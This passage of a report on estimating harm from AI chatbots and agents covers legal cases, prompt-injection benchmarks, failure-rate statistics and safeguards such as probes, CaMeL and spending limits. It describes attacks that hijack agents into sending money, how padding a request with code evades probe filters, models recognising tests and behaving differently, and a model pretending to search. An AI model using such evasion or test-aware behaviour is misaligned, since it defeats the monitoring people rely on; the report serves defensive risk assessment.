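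In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

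Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's promise, the tribunal accepted that he had relied on it, and his loss was the difference between two fares. The tribunal therefore made a finding on each point that the bromide report had to leave open. Its ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it is an early example of an operator paying for its chatbot's false promise.

The case proves less about generative models, because the chatbot may have been an older kind that selects prewritten answers. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and the conversation took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. The type of chatbot was irrelevant to Moffatt's claim, but the ruling should not count as evidence of how often language models invent refunds.

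### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Tech Policy Press, which reported the suits in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), says the company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

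These are allegations, and a complaint contains the facts that favour the side that wrote it. Even if the states win, that might not settle whether ChatGPT injured anyone, because under American consumer law a state can often win by showing that a company made misleading claims about its product, without proving that the product caused a particular death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

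In this case the conversations still exist, so a court can check what the chatbot wrote. It is harder to determine whether the boy would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which makes the alleged failure more plausible but cannot establish that it caused his death.

The argument about terms of use also affects how researchers count such cases. If they class a jailbreak by a suicidal teenager as misuse, they leave it out of the count of failures with ordinary users, even though people in distress are a foreseeable part of any widely used chatbot's audience.

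### Agents that gave away money

In March 2025 aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies on X, sent 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, to a stranger. Its maintainer said that an intruder had gained access to the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two malicious replies. As with the falsified records in Yan and colleagues' study, the attacker first had to break into the system, so better account security would have prevented the loss.

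The other agent, Freysa, lost its money through conversation alone. Its developers created it in November 2024 as a public game and told it never to release the prize it held. Players paid a fee for each message, and the fees increased the prize. After 481 failed attempts, one message led the agent to send the winner 13.19 ether, about $47,000.

The agent lost everything it held after one success in 482 attempts, an attack success rate of 0.2% that would look excellent in a benchmark. If nothing outside the model limits the payment, an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. The game was more like a public experiment with real money and does not count as a theft, because the developers had invited the attacks and the players had accepted the rules.

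Neither case involved false news, the attack that worked best in Wang and Saxena's experiments. A loss caused by false news would be harder to recognise than an unexplained transfer to a stranger, because an agent that sells shares in response to a forged report makes what looks like an ordinary trade. The customer may blame the market, and any profit the forger makes would appear in someone else's account. Investigators would need the news feed and the agent's full input from the moment of the trade.

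### Why cases do not add up to a rate

The known cases are an unrepresentative sample of all failures. Doctors published the bromide case because the diagnosis is rare and the story striking. Moffatt could prove his claim because he had kept a screenshot. Mindgard tested a company that had just been in the news for prescribing drugs. Most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark were omissions, but a patient who receives incomplete advice and slowly gets worse may never connect the two. The public record therefore probably underrepresents omissions relative to bizarre answers.

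Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, told reporters that courts have not worked out who is liable when medical AI causes harm, mostly because nobody has brought them such cases, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She saw little evidence that many such claims were coming. Few claims could mean few injuries, but a company's terms can also discourage people from suing. Doctronic's terms denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals in the pilot.

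The number of cases also means little without the number of users. Hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*. Suppose the number is 300 million and one user in a million suffers a severe injury each year because of the advice. That would be 300 injuries a year, enough for frequent news stories, although the risk to each user would be tiny. If only ten of the injuries became public, an observer who ignored unreported cases would underestimate the risk by a factor of 30.

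A record with no injuries can mislead in the same way. Nolla's AI can issue acne prescriptions without prior approval only after a first stage of 100 patients with no serious adverse events. If the true rate of such events were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. Two physicians also approve every prescription in that stage, so seeing none would mainly show that the AI and the physicians are safe together.

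Finally, a case report has no comparison group. The man with bromide poisoning might have found the same substitute through a search engine, and some users who were harmed after using a chatbot might have been harmed anyway. Case reports also miss benefits, because nobody writes one about a patient who avoided an injury thanks to a chatbot's warning. Randomised studies can estimate both harms and benefits, but they are usually too small to detect injuries this rare.

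### What incident databases add

Incident databases collect such cases so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts reports from the public and groups all coverage of an event under one entry, so that a widely reported case is counted only once. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and separates *incidents*, which caused harm, from *hazards*, which plausibly could have.

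The distinction between incidents and hazards is useful for attack research. OECD's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail, Enabling Spread of Health Disinformation* (2025) describes how researchers manipulated models into giving false health answers with invented citations. The monitor classed it as a hazard because the coverage reported no harm. By the same rule, Mindgard's test of Doctronic would be a hazard and the bromide poisoning an incident. Counting the two together would make attacks look more harmful than the record shows, because security companies can produce as many demonstrations as they have time for.

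The classification can be no more reliable than the underlying reports. Monitors that rely on news reports cannot inspect private conversations, and a lawsuit's allegations can enter a database years before a court rules on them. The number of entries may also grow because there are more users or journalists are more interested, rather than because models have become more dangerous. A database can show which kinds of failure have occurred and in which products, and this helps developers decide what to test.

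Estimating an incident rate also requires records of uses in which nothing went wrong. Utah's pilot could supply them, because Doctronic must report to the state every month and renewals can be counted from the prescriptions. The pilot's figures will be more informative if the independent evaluators also follow up with patients whose renewals raised no concern, because the AI and the reviewing physicians could have missed the same facts.

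## From a test result to the risk in use

Incident records cannot yet supply a failure rate, so an operator who wants to estimate harm has to build the estimate from separate measurements:

expected harm = uses × share exposed × success rate × share acted on × loss

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions and an attacker's text reaches 100 of them, or one in 10,000. If the attack succeeds half the time and users act on half of the corrupted answers, they make 25 harmful decisions. At an average loss of $400 each, the expected harm is $10,000.

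An attack experiment measures only the success rate, which is seldom the most uncertain factor. Raising that rate from 50% to 100% would double the harm, but the searches of résumés and web pages suggest that exposure can vary a thousandfold. The share of wrong answers that people act on is also hard to estimate from other studies, because the estimate must be based on people who saw a wrong answer, and they may doubt strange advice more than ordinary advice.

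The formula also applies when there is no attacker. If 10% of a million messages use wording that the tests didn't include, the chatbot fails on 1% of those, and half of the affected users act on the answer, the result is 500 harmful decisions. A fault that causes failures 1% of the time can therefore do more harm than an attack that succeeds 50% of the time, if many more people encounter the fault.

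Multiplying an attack's success rate by an average loss can mislead when some outcomes are much worse than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST, describes five hijacking tasks for an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. An operator should calculate the expected harm of each outcome separately and then add the results.

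### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose the clinic's chatbot passes all 300 cases in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Statisticians usually treat p as ruled out once this chance falls below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. For any large number n of clean trials, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

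| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Some researchers use a stricter convention. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives an upper limit of 3.6% where no attack succeeded, which matches a two-sided calculation for 100 trials.

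The calculation fails if the trials are too similar. If a chatbot tends to fail on the same questions, asking 30 questions ten times each is closer to 30 trials than to 300, and a failure rate of almost 10% is still possible after 30 trials without a failure. The same problem affects a result in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that a check in ordinary software let no secrets leak in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02%, but a program developed many of those attacks from earlier ones, so they were not independent. The result is strong evidence that the check works against that attacker, but it gives no exact limit for others.

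### When an attacker can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the setting. A user of a public chatbot can keep trying, but someone who hides text in a patient's scan may have one chance per patient.

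Real success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. On a single target, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but an average over many targets improves more slowly because attempts on the hardest ones keep failing. For example, if each attempt succeeds 20% of the time on half the targets and never on the other half, the average success rate is 10% after one attempt and can't exceed 50% after any number of attempts.

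*Depth, Not Breadth* found that some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others rarely or never did. With one attack method on an undefended Llama model, the share of requests that had succeeded at least once rose from 11% after one attempt to 89% after 100. The average success rate understates the chances of an attacker who will accept any harmful output, because that attacker can look for the requests most likely to succeed. It may overstate the chances of someone who needs one particular output.

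### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of 1,000 messages will usually miss a failure that only one message in 100,000 would trigger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from the messages a model handled correctly. A model's replies to the same message vary, so each message has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A message that triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 replies will almost certainly pass a single test, but it is closer to failure than one that triggers it once in a billion.

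The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then assumes that, among the highest scores,

log(share of messages that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer messages. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics dealing with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

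Suppose one message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here the exponent goes from −4 to −3, a factor of three-quarters, so the next two values are −2.25 and −1.69. These give a forecast elicitation probability of about 0.6% for the worst message in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

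Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

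The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply across a deployment. This is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all messages, where p is the probability that a given message elicits a bad reply. The chance can be high even if p is low for every message. With 500,000 messages that each have a p of one in 100,000, it is over 99%.

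All these forecasts assume that the test messages and later ones come from the same population, and that attackers do not adapt. They also extend at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

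One cause of forecast error that Schwarzer and Niekum identify is a rare kind of input missing from the test. Suppose one patient in 5,000 asks about warfarin in Somali. A test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no such question, but a million uses will include about 200. If the chatbot fails only on those questions, extrapolating from its scores on the others will not reveal the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its ordinary scores predict its worst ones. In an artificial game where a model guards a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

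Other methods make rare failures common enough to count, then correct the estimate for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to match the original. This method can estimate a probability near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5% chance of containing a single failure that rare. However, the estimate applies to one prompt, not to the mix of prompts in use.

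Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a severe failure in stages. If one prompt in ten leads to a mild failure, and one in ten of those leads to a severe one, the probability of a severe failure is one in 100. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. Software generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

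### Replaying real conversations

A developer with records of past use can measure the failure rate more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies to predict how often the model would fail. After the model's release, they compared the predicted rates with the actual ones. The method in effect measures exposure and failure together, since each kind of conversation appears as often as it did in real use.

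The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5-series models. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst error was predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a model using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, when the actual rate was 35.2.

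The method is still likely to miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. It also regenerates a single reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond. A hospital with suitable permission could still replay its own patients' questions before changing models, and would learn more about its own risk than from a published benchmark.

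### Failing one at a time or all at once

Suppose 400 trading agents each have a 5% chance of misreading a news report. If they fail independently, about 20 will fail, usually between 12 and 28, and almost never more than 40. If they always fail together, there is a 5% chance that all 400 will fail and a 95% chance that none will. The average is 20 in both cases, so the formula for expected harm gives the same result unless the loss from each failure depends on how many agents fail at once. Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes showed that it does in a market.

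Most real cases lie between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for the number of independent agents that N correlated ones are worth:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always fail together. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B answering questions based on common misconceptions. At that correlation, 400 agents are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which is hardly more than 10 agents would provide. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make 400 agents equivalent to about 80 independent ones.

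Mixing models helps somewhat. In the same study, the correlation between different small models was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, warns that a shared base model could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models and adding conventional calculations that do not use a language model.

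A high correlation between models' errors does not necessarily mean that the models share a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. For an operator, a more useful test is to give many agents the same false report and count how many make the same harmful trade.

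### Why tests can overstate the risk

Many experiments give the attacker unusual access or resources. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume ample computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the model. They test whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. That is a sound way to judge a defence, but a success rate measured under those conditions does not apply to a fraudster who has only a public account. An intensive search can also find failures that, as Jones and colleagues point out, are too rare ever to come up in practice.

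Tests of a model alone leave out the checks around it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all eventually leaked every planted secret, although a check outside the model can stop such leaks. Goh and colleagues suggest that a hospital assistant could prepare changes to a patient's medication list but need a clinician's approval before making them. If a check stopped 90% of corrupted answers, the harmful decisions in the first example would fall from 25 to 2.5.

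Finally, attack success rates are measured only on inputs that contain an attack. Few real inputs do, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they searched the web. Treating a 90% success rate as a 90% risk assumes that every real input contains an attack.

### Why tests can understate the risk

Results on a fixed set of old attacks are weak evidence of how well a system will resist an attacker who adapts. Against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack that CAISI tried succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the fixed test used 420 cases,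 while the adaptive test used only 40 that were already known to be vulnerable. A failed adaptive attack does not prove that a system is safe either. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated search made no progress against most of the defended models, but the researchers did not count this as robustness because the search may have been too weak.

If an agent remembers past conversations, an attacker can steal more data and an attack can last longer. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which malicious text on web pages extracted users' earlier conversations with an agent. A test that starts every conversation with an empty history cannot detect this. It also misses notes that an attacker plants in the agent's memory to affect later answers. Since one note can affect many answers, one exposure in the formula may have to count as many.

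Tools increase the harm from each successful attack. CAISI extended an existing benchmark with tasks such as running an attacker's program or copying a user's files in bulk, and it could often get the agent to carry them out. An attack success rate measured on a chatbot that only writes text would not reflect this harm.

A test result can also go out of date while the product keeps its name. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. They caution that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments contributed to this. Such adjustments still matter to an operator such as a clinic, which may not know that the supplier has made them. Repeating a small fixed test every week would catch large changes.

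Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. This shows that the model can easily recognise these tests when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested during them. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use.

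Researchers disagree about how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested hardly changed the answers of several open-weight models, and others in which such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also cites evidence that training a model on descriptions of how tests work can raise its safety scores without the model ever mentioning a test, so reading its reasoning would not expose the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect vary between models, so a recognisable test could also make some models look worse than they are. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that reveal a test. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of test recognition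 stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

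## How well safeguards hold and who has them

Safeguards can reduce expected harm by keeping an attack from reaching the model (filters), making the model less likely to obey it (training), or reducing the damage if the model does obey (limits in ordinary software). The right wording may get an attack past a filter or a trained model, but it can't change a payment cap that other software enforces.

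### Training models to resist

Developers train models on documents that contain planted instructions, and reward them for continuing with the user's task. The security company Gray Swan tests these models with 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. In 37 scenarios, an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen while an attacker tries to make it leak data, destroy files or send money.

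In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against the model 1.0% of the time. The rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most other models, it was between 24% and 53%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's general misuse filters, while the other companies' public services may or may not have included safeguards.

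Such scores also change when the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* puts Opus 5's rate on an earlier version of the benchmark at 2.0%. The rate more than doubled after the test grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, though the safeguards around the model may also have differed.

Defences that score well against fixed attacks do much worse against adaptive ones. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning turned on. The filter inspects tool output before the model acts on it.

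| Model | Without the injection filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Even with the filter, at least one attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive because the program had trained on the same scenarios and a real attacker would risk detection after many failures.

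Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test came after another safeguard, a classifier that looks for hacking, had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier passed on about 64% of the requests, and the older model was far easier to fool. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but these may have been easier to resist because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. An operator still has to test the whole product, because a safeguard against misuse by customers can weaken the product's protection against outsiders.

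Results were better outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer screen, a trained attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In a web browser, prepared attacks succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's full set. VentureBeat reports that single attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen without safeguards. The tests may have differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress.

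Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. However, when run as an agent without extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Resisting instructions hidden in third-party text is a separate ability from refusing a user's malicious requests, so improvement in one does not reliably predict improvement in the other.

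None of these injection scores reflects how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would score perfectly, but it could not help a patient who asked it to turn the instructions in her hospital letter into a list of reminders. A clinic should therefore test both whether a model resists injected instructions and whether it can still do legitimate tasks like this one.

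### Filters and the inputs they miss

Safeguards can add more protection than a new generation of models. Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, with an attacker that combined many known techniques. Without safeguards, the attacker's success rate was 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the later and larger Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards lowered these rates to 2.0% and 1.4%. An older set lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%, so customers can infer very little about a product's security from the fact that it has safeguards.

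Filters also catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers that send sensitive requests to an older model sometimes send harmless ones too. The user still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. The classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including correct triggers.

A filter is usually a trained model itself, so distribution shift can make it fail too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These filters are *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal states. Because the model computes those states anyway, a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that a language model would need to judge each request.

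The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that also contained large amounts of ordinary code. Harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe scores each token and flags the prompt as dangerous if the average is positive. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score +3. On its own, it averages +3, and the probe flags it. Adding 100,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1 lowers the average to almost −1, so the probe lets the request through.

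The design Kramár and colleagues chose instead takes a weighted average of the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A short harmful passage therefore counts the same however long the prompt is. The table compares several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the judge.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
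|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10% | 88% | 43% | 0% |
| Highest ten-token stretch | 9% | 3% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 8% | 0% | 4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 21% | 0.7% |

The chosen probe solved the problem of length but still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. The probe that relies on the highest-scoring single tokens caught nearly all of these, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, which would make it unusable. Even a 1.2% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the chosen probe flags about 120 harmless prompts for every attack it catches.

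Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. A cheaper improvement was to use the probe for clear cases and send the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

A clinic could have the same problem if its filter was trained on short questions and a patient pastes in her entire medical record. Tests on short questions would not reveal it. Forged guidelines need a different safeguard, such as Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph check.

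### When software gives a stranger the user's authority

Even a well-trained model cannot treat its user and a stranger differently if the surrounding software labels them alike. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) found this kind of fault in OpenClaw, a popular program that connects a model to a person's files and accounts. They ran it on a real server with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. In 169 test cases, they used planted text or code to try to make the agent take harmful actions, such as disabling a firewall, forwarding a summary of private emails or sending money. A language model judged the results, and the team checked for actual effects, such as a sent email.

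The table shows the attack success rate for five models from early 2026.

| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Code repository (4 cases) | Local file (50 cases) | Email (50 cases) | Public web post (50 cases) | All 169 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 6% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 100% | 34% | 20% | 0% | 27.2% |
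| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12% | 20% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack worked because OpenClaw presented messages from anyone in the group as if the user had written them. A model that obeyed these messages was following the order of authority it had learned. This mislabelling accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, and correcting it might protect that model's users more than further training would.

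The overall rates depend heavily on how many cases each channel contributed. Weighting all five channels equally would give a range of 30% to 52% instead of 10.7% to 29.6%. The useful figures for an operator are the rates for the channels its agent reads, although the four repository cases are too few for a precise estimate.

### Separating instructions from data by design

Correct labels help only if the model follows them, so some designs enforce restrictions outside the model. In CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts details such as a name or date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each detail and blocks any action that its rules forbid for details from that source.

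Suppose a patient asks an assistant to book an appointment with the doctor named in a letter. Under CaMeL, the letter can supply the doctor's name, but an instruction in it to email her records to a stranger has no effect, because the program CaMeL runs contains no such step. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected system, 77% compared with 84% in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. Someone must also write its rules, and it suits tasks whose steps are clear before the agent reads anything.

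Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES, which controls where information may flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The company also marks untrusted text to help a model recognise it, but marking alone leaves the final decision to the model.

Separation helps least when the untrusted content is supposed to determine the action. A trading agent reads news to decide whether to sell. The design can stop a forged report of a chief executive's arrest from adding a new step, but selling after serious bad news is already one of the agent's steps. A clinic's chatbot that consults a forged guideline on whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will likewise get the wrong answer, because the design lets it use guidelines for that purpose. Combining reports from several agents reduced such errors in one of Wang and Saxena's arrangements, but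 debate between agents did not.

### Permissions and spending limits

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that checks an agent's actions before they happen. A filter scans the input for familiar signs of injection. Fixed rules then allow each requested action, block it or send it to a person for approval. The decision depends on what the action would do, so reading a local file may be acceptable while sending its contents to an outside address is not. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero.

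Zhao and colleagues warn against taking this result as evidence of general protection, because they wrote seven of the rules for the resources attacked in the benchmark. The zero also treats actions held for a person's approval as stopped. A tired user who approves everything would let some of those attacks through, and in experiments, physicians have often missed errors during review.

The defence rarely interrupted harmless work. Across 123 ordinary tasks, it held eight of 899 actions for approval and blocked one. These interruptions affected at most nine tasks, or about 7%. Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions when an agent handles more sensitive resources, because their extra rules did not cover many of the tools in these tasks.

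Goh and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for hospitals. Software would verify the user's identity, screen the input and check that the model has permission for each action, and a clinician would approve any change to a medical record. They also advise starting with clearly bounded tasks, so that a hospital knows what data the model can reach and what it can change. The paper does not test how much harm these layers would prevent together.

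Payment limits work even if every other protection fails. If software had capped each of Freysa's payments at $500, the one message that defeated the agent would have cost $500 instead of about $47,000. Automatic freezes and loss limits had a similar effect in Wang and Saxena's market simulations. However, payment caps make larger legitimate payments wait for approval.

New payment systems for agents include some of these protections. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that lets an owner set spending limits and revoke an agent's authority. Other systems hold a payment in escrow until someone confirms that the seller has delivered. But in early 2026, ERC-8004 was still a draft and little used. The proposers of a related standard reported that agents on one platform had exchanged more than $3 million without escrow or verification, though this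 figure was unaudited.

### Who has these safeguards

The best protection is often built into a product rather than the model it uses. Anthropic's browser and coding products can combine an injection filter with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, which is now the default in its coding agent. A clinic that builds its own chatbot on the same model cannot assume it gets the same protection, so it has to ask which safeguards the published scores included and which of those it will receive.

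There is much less evidence about the organisations that deploy models than about the models themselves. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they need better controls. The figure also combines two gaps, so it does not show how many banks could not switch off a faulty model. A bank whose model only summarises documents also has less need of a kill switch than one whose model moves money.

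Wang and Saxena's audit of trading agents covered academic designs, so it cannot show which controls commercial brokers have added. Goh and colleagues' framework describes the safeguards hospitals should have but does not show how many hospitals have them.

### What the law requires

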